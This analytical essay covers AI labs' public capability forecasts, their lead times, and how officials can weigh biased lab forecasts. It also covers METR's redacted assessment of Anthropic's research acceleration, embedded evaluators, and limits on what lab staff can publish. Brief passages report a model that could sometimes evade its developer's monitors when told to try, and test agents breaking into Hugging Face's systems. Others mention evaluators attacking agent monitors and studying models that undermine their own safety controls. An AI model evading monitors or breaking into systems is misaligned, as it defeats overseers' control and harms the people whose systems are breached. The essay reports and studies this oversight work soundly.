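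The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for anyone to check its data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later examined Anthropic's public ledger, nearly five months into the project, and found that Anthropic had marked 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, or 0.8 percent.

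That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had told them about fewer than one in ten of the findings. About 8 percent of the reported findings were marked as fixed. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, about twice as many as the ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent, so some of the backlog was less urgent than it seemed.

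Companies repairing their own code did much better. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The difference suggests that the slow stage is getting volunteers and outside reviewers to check each report. A forecast of the model's hacking skill would not reveal this. A policy team that had asked open-source maintainers in 2025 how many reports they could handle might have proposed paying for more reviewers before the reports arrived.

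#### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave much less notice with its next warning. On August 7, the company said that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in an unreleased model called Astra. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human guidance.

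OpenAI was commendably quick to tell the public, but Astra already existed, and some of the safeguards due during its development weren't ready. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and described delays to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI had begun some of these delays for another reason, pausing certain training for two weeks after agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its security and held back one large training run until August 28.

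GPT-6 Astra went on general release on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

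Six months before the August warning, OpenAI had just released its first "High" model. That would have been a natural time to ask how soon a "Critical" model might follow and what governments should have in place by then.

#### Biology

OpenAI gave a similar warning in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" threshold in biology. It described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. GPT-5, released that August, had the safeguards for a "High" model, so the public had at most a little over two months' notice.

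| Public warning | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: models approaching "High" in biology | GPT-5 released with "High" safeguards, August 2025 | About two months at most |
| November 19, 2025: models will soon reach "High" in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as "High", February 5, 2026 | 78 days |
| June 2, 2026: many companies will match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months | GPT-6 Astra released by one competitor, September 3, 2026 | 93 days |
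| August 7, 2026: Astra may be "Critical" in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra released, September 3, 2026 | 27 days |

Each of these warnings reached the public less than four months before the first relevant model arrived. That was enough time for a lab to finish its own safeguards, but not for most of the slower responses. Lab staff may have known earlier and could have briefed governments privately, but the published record doesn't show it.

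### Rules that require forecasts

Labs mostly choose whether to publish a forecast. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to make one. A signatory has to estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers. The company also has to justify the estimate and state its main assumptions and uncertainties.

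Signing is voluntary, though companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. The code sets no standard of accuracy for these estimates, and it doesn't require any government to prepare for the dates it receives. Officials could still plan around the estimates and later compare them with what happened.

A forecast can also trigger a company's own rules. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research acceleration, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic first told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10 it filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

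One day earlier, Anthropic had said in a published safety assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the assessment covered only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also took account of the progress Anthropic expected later. Waiting for a model that clearly met the threshold would have been easier to defend with data, but by then that model could already have been helping to build its successor.

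The Anthropic Institute helped prepare for the declaration by publishing *When AI builds itself* five months earlier, in June. The paper presented evidence from inside Anthropic about how AI was speeding up engineering and research. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic had always meant its thresholds to influence people outside the company. When it reached one, it would adopt safeguards itself and use its evidence to urge governments and other companies to act.

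Something like this happened on November 30, when Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking toward them (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also announced that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz (2026)) reports that the delay affects pre-training, the first main stage, and will last until at least January while the company addresses safety and security concerns. Anthropic can't test a model it hasn't trained, so it must have based the decision at least partly on what it expects the model to be like. Delaying at this stage also leaves more time to prepare than OpenAI had in August, when Astra was already far along.

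### Do forecasts improve policy?

In *Powerless Predictions*, written about a month after *AI 2027* appeared, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that sophisticated forecasts have been "remarkably ineffective" at improving the policy work of the people closest to the forecasters. He thinks many of the forecasts are good, but that almost nobody turns them into a political strategy. As a result, he argues, policy groups base their campaigns on current conditions, which change as the technology advances.

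Leicht's examples are from 2023 and 2024. AI safety advocates failed to anticipate that growing commercial use would change governments' incentives, or that close association with one political party would put their achievements at risk when another party took power. They also supported rules based on the computing power used in training, although that was becoming a less precise measure of what a model could do. He believes people who had taken their own community's forecasts seriously could have predicted much of this.

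Leicht thinks preparation matters more in AI policy than in most fields. Politicians have few fixed views about AI, so a major incident can create an unusual but brief opportunity to pass something. Only a group that has already prepared a proposal and earned a reputation on the issue can use it. Some policy professionals say that, in their experience, an hour spent reacting to events is worth more than ten hours spent preparing for them, and Leicht accepts that this may be true in most other fields.

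The cases from 2025 and 2026 partly answer Leicht's objection. OpenAI expected "High" cyber capability and had safeguards and a pilot access program ready when it came. Anthropic's forecast about its competitors accompanied a large expansion of Project Glasswing. In both cases people used a forecast to decide what to do, the step Leicht says is missing. He was writing about outside policy groups, though, whereas a lab can change its own release plans without persuading anyone. OpenAI's framework would also have required safeguards for a "High" model even if the company hadn't predicted one, so the forecast probably affected when the work began more than whether it happened.

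His objection holds up better for legislation. None of the warnings in the table led directly to a new law before the capability arrived. Labs do write legislative text in advance, and Anthropic was circulating a draft AI bill in Congress by October, but a draft is only the fifth of the seven steps. As an exception, Leicht credits people who linked frontier AI to national security with real success, and cybersecurity fits that description well. Officials already had agencies, budgets and a vocabulary for dealing with hackers, so they knew how to use a forecast about hacking.

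Forecasts about jobs are harder to turn into policy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that "prediction is hard" and gives AI's effect on employment as its example, so it recommends measuring what is happening instead. That is reasonable when damage builds slowly and governments can correct it, but much less helpful if many people lose their jobs during the year a legislature spends debating a response.

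Leicht's remedy is for each policy organization to bet on one specific prediction and choose its allies, staff and proposals accordingly. A group that expected mass job losses, for instance, would work closely with unions and might become irrelevant if the losses never came. The simple decision rule leaves out that a credible position on an issue takes years to build and that nobody can hold ten at once. A lab has the resources to draft ten proposals, but if the crisis is about jobs, legislators may still prefer to hear from the unions.

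## Why outsiders discount a lab's forecasts

Legislators have good reason to be wary of a lab's forecasts. The lab knows more about coming models than they do, has a stake in what they believe, and makes claims they can't check. They should therefore give its forecast less weight than the same forecast from someone equally well informed who has no such stake.

Each part of this argument is true to some degree, but it doesn't show how much to discount a lab's forecasts. Discounting them too much is also a mistake. Company leaders' forecasts of AI progress over the past 18 months were more accurate than most other groups', so anyone who dismissed them as salesmanship would have been badly prepared.

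### How much more the lab knows

METR's assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, published on November 5, drew on scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the pace of progress. That argument no longer holds once the unreleased models are included.

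METR's report changed the minds of people who follow AI full time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that this would happen before 2029. After the report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A legislator with one aide for technology presumably knows much less about AI progress than these forecasters did before the report.

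Labs have a much smaller advantage in interpreting the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of their speed-up came from AI. If insiders disagree about what their numbers mean, a single confident figure from the company probably leaves out some of that disagreement.

Staff impressions can also be a poor guide. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast. A researcher who can now write code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

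In a forum thread started by wunan, one outsider refused to believe Anthropic's report that heavy users of its model felt twice as productive, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. That was a good objection to the measure, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that Anthropic's research wasn't speeding up.

### How to listen to a biased adviser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from an expert with a known bias. In the simplest version, an adviser knows a number, the state, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A decision-maker doesn't know the state but wants a decision that matches it. The adviser wants the decision to be higher than the state by an amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the decision and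 the one they wanted. The adviser's message doesn't directly affect either loss, and nobody can check whether it is true.

Suppose a lab forecasts how strict the rules for next year's models will need to be, on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 1 (the strictest rules anyone has proposed). The lab wants rules that are 0.1 stricter than an official would choose. If the official believed every forecast, a lab that knew the right number was 0.4 would report 0.5. An official who realized this would subtract 0.1, the lab would add more to compensate, and soon the official could not believe any exact number.

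The official can still believe the lab if its messages are vague. For example, if b is 0.1, the lab can call the state "low" when it is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The official reads "low" as 0.15 and "high" as 0.65, the middle of each range. If the state is exactly 0.3, the lab wants a decision of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when the state is above, so it has no reason to lie.

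The same reasoning gives the general rule. For the adviser to be indifferent at every boundary, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to 1 when:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must exceed zero, the lab can send at most N distinct messages that the official will believe, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The last column below compares the official's average squared error with what it would be if the official ignored the lab.

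| Bias (b) | Most messages that can be believed | Error removed by listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

When only one message is possible, the lab sends it whatever the true state is, and the official learns nothing. But even with a bias of 0.1, the official does much better by listening to the lab than by ignoring it, though some precision is lost. A lab might say there is a 70 percent chance of some ability by next June, and a sensible listener might hear only "fairly soon". This is a serious problem for a frontier policy team, because its forecasts need dates and probabilities to be useful.

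A lab that makes forecasts every few months has a reputation to protect, and someone can score its forecasts within a year. Provided that somebody keeps the scores, the lab should be more careful than if it made only one forecast, as the simplest model assumes.

#### When listeners can check

The result changes if the adviser can withhold evidence but not fake it, a case Paul Milgrom analyzed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If several labs want to look safe and officials know that each has a test result, the lab with the best result publishes it. Officials then assume that the silent labs did worse, so the lab with the next-best result gains by publishing too. This continues until only the lab with the worst result has nothing to gain, so officials can treat silence almost as an admission of a bad result.

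This depends on the lab having no innocent reason to stay silent. AI labs usually have one, because the details of a result might help competitors or attackers. An official who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether it hides bad news or a valuable training method.

#### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Listeners may also be unsure which way a lab leans. Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász's *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (2008) shows that this uncertainty can make the lab's messages more informative. Suppose the lab has a bias of 0.25, which would make its messages worthless if the official knew its direction, but is equally likely to want stricter or looser rules than the official. Two informative messages are then possible, "low" and "high", which the official takes to mean about 0.31 and 0.69. A lab that wants stricter rules says "high" whenever the state is above 0.25,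 and one that wants looser rules says it only above 0.75. "High" is still informative because it may have come from a lab that wants looser rules.

Many listeners are sure they know which way a lab's forecast is biased, but they disagree about the direction. An official who suspects the lab of exaggerating will assume the danger is smaller than forecast, while a campaigner who suspects it of playing down the danger will assume the danger is greater. The two may end up disagreeing more than they did before the lab published anything.

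### Which way do the labs lean?

The best-known accusation of exaggeration came in October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay in which he compared AI to a real and mysterious creature and admitted he was afraid of where it was heading. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets rules written for its own benefit. On this view, frightening forecasts lead to safety laws that Anthropic can afford to obey but its smaller rivals can't.

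Dario Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's Senate Bill 53, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. This is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its large competitors. The law mostly requires things Anthropic was already doing, so a competitor with looser practices would have to change more.

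Anthropic's expensive decisions are better evidence of its sincerity than its arguments are. It withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April and has now delayed training its next model. A company that only wanted to scare legislators could have published the warnings and sold the model anyway. Skeptics can still argue that withholding one model is good advertising for the next.

Other critics, including Gary Marcus, think labs make grand forecasts to attract investors. An executive who predicts that AI will soon do most office work is also describing an enormous market for the company's product. Amodei recognized the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), explaining that he had mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can come across as propagandists.

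Clark was similarly open about his position when he published his October speech to the IMF meeting. In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he calls himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the people causing it, and a translator between communities, and says he is trying to be truthful about his own culpability. He told the IMF audience that "the singularity is here", meaning a period in which AI greatly speeds up science as a whole. He cited, among other evidence, that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Admitting a conflict of interest is honest, but an IMF economist still can't tell from it how far to adjust the forecast. The code figure illustrates the difficulty, since it is five times METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and the two measure different things.

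The opposite suspicion is that labs make mild forecasts to avoid regulation or triggering their own safety rules. Until this year, outsiders had little direct evidence for this, because they would have needed to compare a lab's public statements with its private ones, as METR has now done.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to use Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

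METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, to put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. It then compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
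| Anthropic's index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of about two means that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two. The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects what the index can show. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look bigger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

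All these estimates concern well-specified tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR listed this limitation among the ways it might be overstating the acceleration, since progress on messier work could be slower. Most of METR's team, but not all, favored the estimate of "about twice".

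The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that this might change.

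#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers when it did. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. They included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

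Because of the redactions, readers can examine the benchmark analysis but not the material that persuaded METR most. The missing analysis of bottlenecks is especially important because METR found nothing that seemed likely to hold back further acceleration, and what happens next year depends largely on whether that is right. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the details were commercially sensitive.

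His explanation is plausible, since competitors would want to know which training methods had improved fastest. But Anthropic could give this innocent reason for silence whether the hidden evidence was reassuring or alarming, so Milgrom's argument doesn't work here. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the assessment at all, though he wanted fewer of them. He also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

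Readers who can't check the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR is a much safer choice, but it has interests of its own. It took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It announced in its *Updates* in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need the labs' money. It does, however, need their permission to do more assessments, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

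Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Partway through METR's work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the decision isn't evidence of a bad result, but the public still has only the company's own account of that division.

#### What Anthropic had said in August

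METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

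Anthropic's threshold for AI research acceleration is a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then, and it criticized the public report for understating the acceleration.

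Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but left out the part of its private assessment that pointed the other way. An official who read only the public version would have thought the threshold was still a safe distance away, while Anthropic's staff privately thought it might already have been crossed. This was a mild form of selective disclosure by the company that critics most often accuse of exaggerating danger.

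Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's report, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, so an outsider could reach this conclusion from the published version alone. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's report wasn't necessarily the reason, because Anthropic's lawyers may have been working on the announcement for some time.

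METR had found a different fault in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this (METR, 2026). That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers would have learned more from knowing which part of Anthropic's report was weak than from discounting the whole report.

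### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Testing a finished model just before release is a poor way to check forecasts, because by then they have come true or failed. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and uses its models, which an outsider with only the final model can't see.

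In September, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading labs, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee level" access. The two companies have since announced rather different arrangements, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
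| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like, for six METR staff | A scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each evaluator publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

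Apollo Research and Transluce have fairly specific assignments as OpenAI's evaluators, and neither is to find out how capable next year's models will be. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior.

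NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the program appears to offer much more restricted access than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but he praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks the program may satisfy its commitments under September's White House accord. He hopes OpenAI is using the pilot as a step toward full access.

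Apollo did obtain one important right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. This is valuable even when the company redacts a great deal, because readers can at least tell which findings rest on hidden evidence.

Anthropic's terms look better as written, but their value depends on what "narrow" means in practice. METR was finishing its acceleration assessment when Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment, and it removed most of the best evidence. If the next report on the same subject loses as much, the promise of narrow redactions will have made little difference to readers.

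### Could outsiders do the forecasting?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside evaluators to do more than verify what labs tell them: they should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from one a lab chose for being friendly.

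Evaluators have already uncovered facts the labs had not published. METR's list of updates includes two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents and found new weaknesses. The acceleration assessment, carried out with fewer than three full-time staff, gave the public its first outside estimate of how fast a leading lab was speeding up.

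Cotra's proposal contains a conflict that she partly acknowledges. She values public evidence because it is the main way companies learn about one another's safety methods, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors might learn from it how to go faster. Evidence about monitoring an AI agent can probably be published without helping competitors much in this way. Evidence about next year's capabilities is much harder to separate from the methods that will produce them, so evaluators will usually face the heaviest redactions when forecasting.

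In the November assessment, for example, Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of how a future model would score, but METR published no forecasts of future models. For now, outsiders can measure a lab's present state well and judge whether its claims are reasonable, but they can't replace its forecasters. A visiting team sees the lab's plans for a few weeks or months, with the lab's permission, while in-house staff see them change every day. They can also tell executives things neither side would want in a public report.

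Evaluators could do much more to make the labs' own forecasts believable. A lab could give its embedded evaluator dated forecasts with probabilities, and the evaluator could keep them private, score them when the dates passed and publish only the scores. Competitors would learn almost nothing about the lab's methods, and the lab couldn't leave out the forecasts that failed. The evaluator would need to choose the questions, since a lab could otherwise score well by predicting things it already knew.

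## Whether staff can publish what the company would rather not say

Under terms Anthropic announced in October, METR can publish its findings about the company. Anthropic can redact details but can't veto a report. The Anthropic Institute, whose staff work at the company all year, has no published terms of this kind. Neither does OpenAI's Strategic Futures, apart from some that its head, Dean Ball, obtained for himself.

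Calling a team independent can mean that its members have any of four powers:

- to choose their own questions;
- to see the company's internal data;
- to publish without the company's approval;
- to keep their jobs after disagreeing with the company in public.

People often have either the freedom to publish or access to a lab's unreleased models, but not both. A tenured professor can choose a question and publish the answer without losing their job, but can't see how an unreleased model behaves. A safety tester inside a lab sees this every day but may need permission to mention it.

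This year, Anthropic let three outside research groups choose their own questions and design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data and left the analysis to the groups, who saw only aggregate data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions".

The choice of research questions also affects what staff can publish, because a company never has to suppress a study that nobody started. AIChief's *Anthropic launches think tank amid Pentagon blacklist battle* reports that even Jack Clark spent most of 2025 on policy issues such as California's Senate Bill 53, rather than on AI research and development and the other subjects he wanted to address.

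### Four departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and he thought people would take his warnings about rapid AI progress more seriously if they didn't come from a company.

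This is good evidence because it is a signed statement by someone who knew the rules well. But Brundage did not identify any paper that OpenAI had stopped, and he was on good terms with the company. Sam Altman commented on a draft of the post, and Brundage encouraged most people to consider working there. While still an employee, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

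Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, speculates that Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job. The company had moved some of his policy research to executives who dealt with governments, and his economists to a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. Brundage had not answered Meyer's questions.

Brundage gained the freedom to publish when he left, but he lost some of his inside information. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept them, because they might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

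OpenAI distributed the rest of Brundage's AGI Readiness team among other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents, left soon afterwards. In a public farewell message, she said she was glad that OpenAI had supported neglected and slightly odd policy research. Her main complaint was that she could no longer see a place for herself to do it there. She also wrote that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her, and she urged her colleagues to say true things even when they were inconvenient. She didn't accuse OpenAI of blocking a publication.

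#### The economists

Tom Cunningham's case is more serious and less well documented. He left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, and in December WIRED reported on his internal farewell message. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives a stronger account, in which he said the team was already more or less functioning as an advocacy arm. Cunningham now works at METR on capability measurement and models of recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

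The rest of the accusation comes from anonymous sources, who told WIRED that at least one other team member had left and that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. They said the company preferred favorable results, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI stopped.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. This could be true without answering the accusation, since a team can grow and still avoid certain findings.

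Suppose a team completes ten sound studies of AI and jobs, five with good news and five with bad. If reviewers indefinitely delay three of the bad ones, the public sees seven studies, five of which (71 percent) have good news. Every published study is accurate, and the company can truthfully say it publishes more than it used to. If the economists then stop proposing studies they expect reviewers to delay, the reviewers will no longer have such studies to delay.

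Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Cunningham's concerns in an internal Slack message that WIRED saw. He wrote that he was not against talking about hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". On this view, a company that may be causing a problem has to build solutions to it as well as describe it.

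That is a reasonable account of a company's duties, but it would make a poor rule for publication. A company that waited to publish each problem until it had an answer would release good news immediately, because good news needs no solution, and hold back its worst news the longest. If AI did cause mass unemployment, legislators would need to know well before OpenAI had worked out what to do.

The economists' place in the company may also have mattered. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is best known for political damage control. Lehane wouldn't have needed to order anyone to change a result, because researchers under him could guess which results would make his job harder.

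#### The chief futurist

Joshua Achiam led Mission Alignment, a team that OpenAI set up in September 2024 and that took over some of Brundage's projects. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that he was to support OpenAI's mission in that role by studying how the world would change.

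Achiam left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, he told staff that no single incident was behind the decision and that he would keep working on safe AI outside a major lab. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit with those of OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI stopped Achiam from publishing.

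In less than two years, OpenAI's long-range policy work passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment, then to a chief futurist, and then to Strategic Futures. Staff who think their team may not exist next year have a reason to avoid annoying executives, even if nobody threatens them.

### What the new teams can publish

Ball made his independence a condition of joining OpenAI. In June 2026 he announced in Hyperdimensional that nobody at the company would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his book, which Penguin Press is due to publish in 2027. He could publicly disagree with OpenAI and its leaders, though he expected no stark differences because he shared many of their objectives.

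He also listed some exceptions. He may be legally unable to comment on a lawsuit involving OpenAI, particularly if he has learned non-public information about it through his job. The same applies to future product releases and other confidential plans.

Almost any employer would insist on these exceptions, but they cover much of what makes a frontier policy team useful. Ball is free to write that OpenAI is wrong about a bill, but probably not that a model due in the spring will have an ability the bill ignores, which only an insider could tell Congress.

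Ball's terms also apply only to his own writing, and he has not said whether his staff have the same freedom in their personal writing. He was a well-known writer who could turn the job down, and a junior researcher would have much less bargaining power. OpenAI's advertisement for the team's program manager lists coordinating "internal review and approval processes" for research, publications and presentations as a duty, but doesn't specify who gives approval or on what grounds they can refuse it.

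Ball reports to Kwon, who wrote the reply to Cunningham. In April, OpenAI moved its government and "OpenAI for Countries" efforts into Kwon's strategy organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Strategic Futures therefore answers to an executive who also manages relationships with governments, and a blunt paper from the team could damage some of those relationships.

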